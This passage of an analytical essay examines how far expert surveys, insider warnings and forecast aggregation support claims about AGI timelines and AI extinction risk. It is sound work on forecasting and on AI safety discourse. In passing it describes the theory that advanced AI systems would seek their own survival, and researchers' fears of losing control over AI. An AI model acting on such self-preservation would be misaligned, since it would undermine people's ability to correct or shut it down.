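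A wide range of dates can reflect each expert's own uncertainty rather than disagreement among experts. In LEAP's AGI forecast, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming that it arrives before 2100. Those dates show how unsure a typical expert is, and they could have been the same if every expert had given identical answers.

Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about timing, only 10% said "a lot". Differences between groups can be even larger, especially on extinction. In Karger's project, the estimates of the concerned participants and the sceptics differed by a factor of 250.

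### How the wording changes the answers

The largest known effect of wording comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the date by which experts gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation was almost 70 years later than the date for every task. Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so slow adoption by employers should not explain the gap.

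Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, which also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about adoption. The question on occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question on tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the experts' date should also quote 2116 until the gap is explained.

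The answers also depend on whether respondents estimate a number of years or a probability. In 2023, half the respondents received a probability, such as 50%, and supplied the number of years, while the other half received a number of years and supplied the probability. In Adamczewski's raw figures for the question on tasks, the median respondent reached 50% after 20 years in the first group and after 40 years in the second. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, and the published forecast gives them equal weight.

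The extinction questions produced inconsistent answers. The median probability was 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, but 5% for the same outcome caused by future AI advances in general. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the first can't be more likely than the second. Different people answered each question, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the difference between 5% and 10% deserves little weight.

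For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers around the world. The survey asked an open question about what worried them most, but didn't ask for the probability of extinction. The figure in Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) is the share who named existential risk. The headline doesn't follow from that figure, because someone can think that extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

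The open question has the advantage that it doesn't suggest extinction to respondents, so the answers are good evidence that few researchers think of extinction first. The UCL team wrote in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers were valuable for what they revealed about experts' perceptions, not for their predictive power.

Experts can be optimistic about AI overall and still be concerned about its risks. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of respondents to the UCL survey saw more benefits than risks in AI, while only 9% saw more risks. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

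Even when a survey question is carefully worded, reports of the results can misstate what the answers mean. In its first wave, LEAP described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of panellists would later say that reality most resembled each one. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, and Wladawsky-Berger's post repeated that description.

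The two statements are different. Suppose one expert is certain that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case, which 23% of the panel will call rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both should answer 23%, although the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute changed its report to match the question after critics, including the blogger titotal, pointed out the error. Readers can't infer from the corrected figure how likely rapid progress is.

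### How the arithmetic moves the headline year

AI Impacts calculated the year 2047 from three estimates by each respondent, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. It fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates to get a probability for every year, then took the mean across respondents for each year. This mean reached 50% in 2047.

Adamczewski looked for weaknesses in both steps. The curves were gamma distributions, which have two adjustable numbers and so usually can't pass through three points. In one case, a respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced these curves with flexible ones that match every point exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

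How the curves are combined matters much more. If five experts give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 50% and 90% for the same year, the mean is about 30% but the median is 5%. In the survey data, the median is lower than the mean in early years and higher in late ones, so a forecast built from medians implies more certainty about when the change will come.

Adamczewski uses the median instead of the mean and merges the answers on tasks and occupations. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. In the published forecast, which covered tasks alone, the corresponding dates were 2031, 2047 and 2110. The same survey can therefore yield a 50% date of either 2047 or 2073, and there is no more reason to treat 2073 as what experts really think than 2047. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean, and only moderate confidence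 in merging the two questions.

The change Adamczewski recommends most confidently is to show the range of opinion. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the experts' probabilities ran from 1% to 60%. This range is less convenient than a single year, but it shows much better how far the experts agree.

### The people who did not answer

If worried researchers are more likely than others to answer a survey about AI's future, the results will exaggerate concern. This non-response bias could be large, since 85% of the invited authors did not respond. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of the 2023 survey also objected to its framing, because a question about extinction may itself encourage people to take extinction seriously. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part. He thought the survey concentrated on how much people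 should worry, when a careful analysis of the risks was needed.

In AI Impacts' account of the methods, Grace replies that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and that AI Impacts paid respondents to attract people with no special interest. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so the extinction questions can't have made many people quit. Women and people who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to respond. The women who did respond expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate probably made the results less alarming.

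The best of these replies is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Activists who rushed to take part therefore can't explain the result.

Some people decline to take part because of their opinions, as Dietterich did. On the lowest of the 2023 figures, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If the authors who did not respond were only half as likely to give that answer, 19% of them would have done so. Respondents were 15% of the invited authors, so even under this harsh assumption, roughly 22% of all those invited would give such an outcome at least a 10% chance, though the median could easily be below 5%.

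The finding that clears the activists also weakens the 5% as evidence of danger. A person who has barely thought about extinction may write 5% to mean "unlikely", and might have written 0.1% on another day. Grace accepts that these guesses are rough and thinks they matter mainly because they refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. That reply is fair, but in making it Grace concedes much of Dietterich's point, because many quick guesses can show that researchers are not confident that AI is safe without showing how dangerous it is.

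LEAP helps a little here because its members forecast regularly and use very small numbers when they think them right. For example, the median expert gives an AI catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030 if progress is slow. The panel's figures of 2% and 10% for the century are therefore unlikely to come only from a habit of writing 5% for anything improbable.

### What the experts agree on

Experts widely support the claim that catastrophic risk from AI is not negligible, if that means a chance of at least 1% over the long run. The median estimate is above that level among the conference authors, the safety leaders and LEAP's experts, even when LEAP's experts assume slow progress. MIT Sloan describes a study of 272 international experts that also found catastrophic risks far above the levels that safety standards normally tolerate. However, many individuals give lower figures, and definitions of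 catastrophe differ between surveys.

Experts agree more on some less dramatic claims. Grace and colleagues found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks deserves higher priority. LEAP's experts, on average, gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity did. Their median forecast was a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

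No particular year for human-level AI or probability of extinction has comparable support. A writer who says that "experts expect AGI by 2047" or "experts put the risk at 5%" has chosen one group of experts, one question wording and one way of combining the answers. Other defensible choices would have given quite different numbers.

Which experts are asked may matter most for forecasts of very fast progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at frontier companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

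## Who is counted as an insider and what pulls on their views

Researchers at AI companies may expect explosive growth more often than academics do because they have seen better evidence. But people who already expect it may be more likely to take jobs at those companies, and working there may change what they are willing to say. Only the first explanation gives an outsider a reason to move towards the insiders' view.

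Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues that it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. But employees' access varies a lot. A researcher who trains an unreleased model knows things that a recruiter at the same company does not. Inside knowledge also goes out of date. Irving's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) draws on almost a decade at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but Irving now works for a nonprofit organisation.

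### Selection before any inside evidence

Suppose 1,000 people could work at an AI company, and 100 of them expect AGI within five years. If 9% of those 100 take a job at one, compared with 1% of the other 900, each group supplies nine new insiders. Half of the new insiders then expect AGI within five years, although none of them has seen any inside evidence and nobody has changed their mind.

More generally, if a share *p* of outsiders hold a view and holders are *k* times as likely to join, then:

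share of new insiders who hold the view = *kp* ÷ (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 9, this is 0.9 ÷ 1.8, or one half. With *k* = 3, it is one quarter. Nobody has measured *k* for any AI company, so the value of 9 is only an illustration.

The nine believers who joined may have had excellent reasons. But a reader who has considered what all 1,000 people think has already counted those reasons, and the reasons don't become stronger when the nine start working together.

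Departures can have the same effect. Suppose a company has 50 believers and 50 doubters, and ten of the doubters leave because they find the work pointless. Believers now make up 50 of 90, or 56%. An outsider who saw this rise might conclude that new evidence had persuaded someone. A change of mind among the original doubters would be much more informative, though their colleagues might have persuaded them without new evidence.

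Fear of AI has a more complicated effect on who becomes or remains an insider. Among people who expect powerful AI, the more frightened tend to join safety teams, so we should expect those teams to be alarmed. Others think the work is too dangerous to do at all, and refuse to join or resign, as Coxon did. Landymore's *Doom and Gloom* describes the earlier departure of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research. He wrote in a letter on leaving that the world was "in peril", but gave few specifics. Each such resignation makes the remaining staff a little calmer on average. Selection therefore probably makes insiders' timelines too short, but it could make their estimates of danger too high or too low.

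The evidence for all this comes from individual cases. Amodei, for example, was discussing the danger in 2013, long before he had inside evidence from Anthropic. No AI company publishes what its recruits believed when they joined.

### Pressures on people who are already inside

Insiders' jobs also give them reasons to say some things and keep quiet about others. These reasons don't all favor the same views, and the evidence that they exist is much stronger than the evidence that they change anyone's forecast.

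| Source of pressure | What it favours | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding and share value | Early dates for powerful AI | Staff hold shares; any effect on their forecasts is conjecture |
| Recruitment | Early dates, because ambitious people want important work | Conjecture |
| Lawsuits and regulation | Silence about danger, because a warning can become evidence in court | Conjecture, and disclosure rules for investors push the other way |
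| Loyalty and promotion | Silence about danger | Current and former staff describe it; nobody has measured it |
| Careers in AI safety | Alarm, because the jobs depend on the danger | Conjecture |
| Academic standing | Scepticism | Some academics scorn bold forecasts; any effect on their colleagues is conjecture |

The best-documented pressure on insiders is to stay silent. Vox reported in May 2024 that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post from September 2026, described video testimonies in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said their companies celebrated people who build new models more than people who urge caution.

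It is harder to say which way money pushes statements about extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw the warnings from Anthropic staff as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing", weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. Critics add that regulation would favour the leading companies. But warnings may also frighten investors and lead to rules that make the product less profitable. Anyone who claims that the warnings are good for business should be able to explain why the benefits outweigh these costs.

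The Jerusalem Post also reports that Anthropic planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is poor evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe. Companies that sell shares have a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong, since investors can sue over a risk the company hid.

The cancer-drug study compared people with the same training and access but different amounts of money at stake, and nobody has done the same for AI forecasts.

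### The July statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They described a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The signatories included safety researchers and people whose jobs are to build more capable models, such as Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. Worry about losing control therefore extends beyond safety teams.

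But the statement gives no probability of extinction, so it doesn't show how worried the signatories are. It also gives no count of the employees who declined to sign. About 12% signed if 10,000 people had the chance, but only 4% if 30,000 did.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An employee who had worried in private could now see that more than a thousand others were willing to say something similar.

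The statement both revealed private views and created pressure to sign. Amodei signed it, which made signing safe for Anthropic's employees and may have made some of them uncomfortable about refusing. A signature is better evidence of the signer's own view if their boss opposed the statement or if they signed before any famous people did, but a list of names doesn't show who signed first.

Some of the comments that accompany *Pacing the Frontier* are more informative than the signatures. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who has spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, described being surprised every few months despite repeatedly revising predictions. Selection into the company can't explain changes of mind that happen after people join. Still, these are two of only 76 people who left comments, and employees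 who found progress disappointing had little reason to sign, let alone comment.

### The September warnings

Coxon's resignation post claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, insiders' public statements understate their alarm. Reporting by Axios gives this some support. Its reporters spoke to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly worried. But neither Coxon's colleagues nor the reporters' contacts are a random sample of insiders.

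Two of those colleagues at Anthropic then spoke publicly. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade, and Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising advanced AI, wrote that the more senior employees are generally more concerned. This counts against the view that the fear is a fashion among the young. Senior staff may worry more because they see more, but they also tend to have joined earlier, when Anthropic was a small group of people who had left OpenAI, many of them already worried about safety. Comparing senior staff who joined early with equally senior staff who joined recently would help separate these explanations.

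Hubinger also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This deserves more weight than the 10% because he leads the relevant team, the claim is about the present, and it does not make his employer look good.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in one of the video testimonies that the chance of extinction was at least 10%, and Irving put it at about 50%. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while the other two have no clear deadline, so the three can't simply be averaged. Irving claims no precision for his figure, which he says reflects unresolved basic disagreements. Axios likewise explains that inside an AI company 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Sources also differ on Hinton's estimate. Axios reports 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists about 50%.

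The warnings revealed some views that were new to the public, but they also put pressure on the views of other insiders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work. Hubinger and Marks spoke up after he did. He may have influenced when they spoke, but they probably didn't get their belief from him, since people who lead safety teams have usually thought about the danger for years. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, likewise describes Paul Christiano as a longstanding believer in the danger. Christiano backed Coxon and saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

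A reader who already knew these people's views learned little from hearing them in the same month. The video testimonies also add little to the count, because Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected them for a project meant to bring such worries to the public.

Coxon's own case is better evidence of sincerity than most. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He still has a financial stake in the industry through his OpenAI shares, but someone who wanted to profit from exciting investors would have stayed until the Anthropic shares arrived.

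Critics also ask why anyone who believes in the danger would keep building AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that industry leaders mention risks of about 10–25% but continue regardless. They may not believe their own figures, or each may think a less careful rival would build the same thing anyway. Coxon gives the second kind of explanation for Anthropic, saying it races because it considers itself the only responsible company (Chivers 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). Such a belief is convenient because it lets people who fear AI keep their jobs building it. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much competition traps them, and that people doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

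### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

The insiders who make the news are mostly alarmed, but companies also publish calmer findings. In October 2026 Google DeepMind released the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the first Gemini 4 model. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress and attributed the model's unusually high score on an internal index to more computing power and investment.

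In a Financial Times interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more excited. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

Both accounts can be true. AI may do a growing share of the work while overall progress stays on trend, because each further improvement is harder to find. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives figures from the safety report that fit this reading. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Google also released three more Gemini 4 models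 between the report and the interview, so Kavukcuoglu had newer evidence than the report contained.

The difference in tone also matches the audiences. Regulators read safety reports, and a finding of rapid self-improvement could bring stricter rules. Investors read the Financial Times, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. The interview might please investors and the report might reassure regulators, so a reader who discounts one for that reason should also discount the other.

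Both accounts are official company statements, so they reveal little about private views. Neither is an appeal to join a cause, though rivals may find it harder to say they have no self-improvement once a company's chief has credited it. The detailed figures deserve more weight than either summary, because Google would find it harder to adjust them for an audience.

### Critics who study the AI safety community

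*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) traces the pursuit of AGI to the related ideologies that make up the acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres link these to twentieth-century eugenics and to hopes of a technological utopia. They argue that many people who race to build AGI and many who warn about it share the same assumptions, so their agreement that AGI is coming is not agreement between opponents. They also argue, on engineering grounds that don't depend on anyone's ideology, that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything.

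*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed account of how the beliefs spread. An epistemic culture is the practices a community uses to decide what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues examine online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other in this community. For example, a student may read a forecast on a forum, follow the forum's career advice, win a prize for an essay on the danger and then produce forecasts that other students read.

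If Ahmed and colleagues are right, a large part of the agreement within AI safety would exist whether or not the danger were real. But they describe a mechanism and do not measure its strength. Scientists in other fields also recruit students and fund work on their own questions, and that alone is no reason to reject a finding about the climate, for example. How much weight the agreement deserves depends mainly on whether someone who found good evidence against the danger could publish it, keep their job and change their colleagues' minds.

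Defenders often reply that many people who warn about AI do so against their own interests. This is a better response to the charge of salesmanship than to the argument from Ahmed and colleagues, because a person can lose money and still gain the respect of the people they most admire. They can also gain public attention, as Coxon did with a post that had more than 110 million views within days.

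A better reply to the sociological critics is that people outside the AI safety community are worried too, including many of the conference authors surveyed by AI Impacts. Critics of AI safety also have a community, with its own conferences, funders and heroes. Gebru founded a research institute that focuses on the harms AI already causes, and probably few of its staff think extinction is the more urgent problem.

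### Familiarity with the arguments

People in AI safety often say that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the theory that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as their own survival.

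Most respondents did not know it. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 33% said the same of the alignment problem itself. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

Respondents who knew AI safety concepts better were more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity was only weakly linked to general concern. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

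Even that 5% may come mostly from the safety researchers. There were only about ten, but they were far less likely than the other experts to call the risks overstated. If they also scored two points higher on the five-point familiarity scale, the correlation would still be between about −0.15 and −0.2, by a rough calculation from the published averages, even if familiarity had nothing to do with concern among the other experts. Most of those safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Only about 10% of the people invited responded, so the respondents may not be representative.

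In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

### Learning or selection

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* goes further, citing the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to safety arguments. The survey can't show that, because people who were already worried may have been more likely to read about instrumental convergence in the first place. Nor would greater belief among people familiar with a subject be enough reason for sceptics to study it more. People who know what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, and few would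 draw that conclusion there.

The same reasoning can also be used against people who are worried. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could say they are afraid because they don't understand how AI works. Anyone who accepts one of these explanations because of a correlation should accept the other too.

In a small experiment, Field had respondents read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article that did not mention extinction, and then rate the statements again. The warnings had no statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence against learning, because only 87 people, about 22 per passage, reached the last part of the survey, and few people change their view of humanity's future in five minutes.

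A longer experiment could do much better. Courses on AI safety often have more applicants than places, and the organisers could choose among qualified applicants by lottery. Suppose 40% of applicants think the danger is serious, and a year later 60% of the lottery's winners and 45% of its losers do. Since chance decided who got a place, the course probably caused about 15 points of the winners' 20-point rise. A second course, taught by sceptics, would show whether people were responding to the arguments or would have followed any confident teacher.

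AI companies could test how much their staff's views come from what people learn at work and how much from who joins and stays. They could ask new recruits for anonymous forecasts on their first day, repeat the questions every year, and keep asking people after they leave. If recruits arrived undecided and changed their minds soon after gaining access to unreleased models, while colleagues without access did not, outsiders would have a much better reason to give weight to the recruits' forecasts.

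## How many independent opinions a consensus contains

If every researcher at an AI company changed their mind after seeing the same unreleased model, their agreement could be strong evidence, but it shouldn't be counted once per researcher. A large group's agreement adds less to a single member's opinion when the members tend to make the same mistakes.

The classic argument for trusting large groups is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose jurors vote on a question with two possible answers, and each independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority of an 11-member jury is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of a 101-member jury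 about 98%. But if each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a 101-member jury is right about 2% of the time.

Independence here means that one juror's mistake does not make another juror's mistake more likely. Jurors who copy each other are not independent, and neither are jurors who never speak to each other but all believe the same lying witness.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen AI models answered legal questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. The majority vote missed some of these answers because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

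### From correlation to a number of opinions

Condorcet's theorem is about votes, but AI forecasts are usually dates or probabilities. Suppose *n* equally reliable experts each estimate the year AGI will arrive. Their errors have a variance (the average squared error) of σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, knowing one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and if ρ is 1, they all make the same error.

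We can split each error into a part that all the experts share and a part that is private to one expert, much as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does for the errors of AI models. The shared part has variance ρσ² and the private part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². When we average the estimates, the private parts tend to cancel, and their variance falls to (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ *n*. The shared part doesn't cancel at all. Therefore:

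variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ *n*

If the experts were fully independent, the average of *k* of them would have a variance of σ² ÷ *k*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of opinions, which is how many independent experts would be as informative as the correlated group:

effective number of opinions = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, who studied how to combine forecasts, published this result in 1985.

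| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | 1,000 experts count as | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The effective number of independent experts cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between experts. At a correlation of 0.1, the 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey would count as about ten independent experts, and another 10,000 respondents would add almost nothing. A large sample is still useful for finding out what researchers believe, but much less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive.

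Finding experts who make different mistakes helps far more than adding experts from the same group. Suppose experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each of two groups and zero between them. Ten experts from each group would together count as 5.4 independent opinions, while a thousand experts from one group would count as about 3.3.

Nobody knows ρ for AGI forecasts, because nobody can calculate their errors before AGI arrives. The closest evidence comes from short-range questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in forecasting crowds. AI researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues could easily have more strongly correlated errors, especially if their past forecasts tended to miss in the same direction.

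### When unanimity lowers confidence

The formula uses an average correlation, but sometimes opinions are independent unless something has gone badly wrong. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, imagine witnesses who try to identify a criminal in a police line-up. The suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. In a fair line-up, each witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and then each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. These figures give the following results:

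| Witnesses who pick the suspect | Chance that the suspect is guilty |
| --- | --- |
| 1 out of 1 | 79% |
| 3 out of 3 | 94% |
| 10 out of 10 | 59% |
| 9 out of 10 | 82% |
| 8 out of 10 | 97% |

When every witness picks the same suspect from a line-up, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three witnesses and never reaches 95%. Ten witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect in only about one in 700 fair line-ups, but they would all pick the suspect in about a third of biased ones. Ten out of ten therefore suggests that the line-up was biased, and the case against the suspect would be much stronger if two of the ten had disagreed. Gunn and colleagues connect this with an ancient Jewish rule that a court must acquit a defendant whom all the judges condemn.

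Even a hundred unanimous witnesses would only bring the chance of guilt back to the original 50%. Unanimity is more suspicious when the question is hard. If witnesses at a fair line-up recognised a guilty suspect 99% of the time, ten identifications out of ten would be normal, and the chance of guilt would be above 99%. So unanimity among experts on an easily measured fact is not suspicious. A hundred experts who all gave the same year for AGI would be much more suspicious, because honest people who thought about it separately would almost certainly give different years.

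### Shared evidence and shared error

A consensus can be right even if its effective number of independent opinions is low. Suppose ten engineers all read the same gauge on a dam and agree that the water pressure is dangerous. All ten are right or wrong together, depending on whether the gauge works. An eleventh reading of the same gauge would add very little evidence, but a second gauge could add a lot.

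When forecasters rely on the same evidence, the quality of that evidence matters more than the number of forecasters. For example, one forecast with a typical error of one year is better than the average of nine independent forecasts with typical errors of six years, which would have a typical error of two years. A sceptic who shows that a thousand AI researchers rely on the same evidence has given a good reason to count them as one opinion, but still has to show that the evidence is flawed.

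### Whom people defer to on timelines

Many people who follow AI closely get their timelines from a handful of forecasters. In an October 2022 survey accompanying Sam Clarke's post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, 91 users of two online forums where AI risk is a common topic named the people they deferred to most on timelines. The top two answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondent's own judgement, each at least twice as common as any of the others. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky.

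Even this short list overstates the number of independent sources. The organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions or arguments, and grouped them with "bio anchors". This is Cotra's model, which estimates how much computing power advanced AI will need by comparison with the human brain. People who defer to Karnofsky and people who defer to Cotra may be relying on much the same reasoning.

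Since anyone on the forums could respond, the survey can't show how common deference is among AI researchers. It probably understates deference among its respondents, because people like to think they have worked things out for themselves. One forum user commented afterwards that even their "own view" came largely from the dates they had heard from Cotra and Kokotajlo.

People can also defer to a shared model without appearing to. In one of Clarke's sample statements, a person has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into the bio anchors model and now has a median of 2030, but doesn't know whether they accept all its assumptions. Someone else might put in different numbers and get 2045. The two forecasts look independent, but if the model leaves out an important obstacle, both will probably be too early.

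### One report and many revised forecasts

In November 2026, Cotra and Kokotajlo both drew on the same report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use.

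By one estimate, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and one that included other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

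The report came out on 5 November. The next day, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the project and had not seen the unredacted report. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, both of the AI Futures Project, commented on Cotra's draft.

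On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their own forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They inferred from METR's figures that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. This means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. After METR's report, all of the project's forecasters expected such a researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They named the report as the "single biggest source" of the change.

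Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and most gave dates in 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods' inputs were independent. One method extended the recent pace of progress in a straight line. Another extended Anthropic's own chart of how far AI had automated its research. A third took the project's old model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. If the figures from Anthropic are misleading, all three will be wrong together. With METR's alternative estimate of 1.4 in place of 1.9, for example, the same 80% share would imply a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3.

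A reader who saw METR's report, Cotra's post and the AI Futures revision within a week had seen one main piece of evidence and two interpretations of it. News stories added no measurements either. AP (2026) cited METR when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### What readers can check

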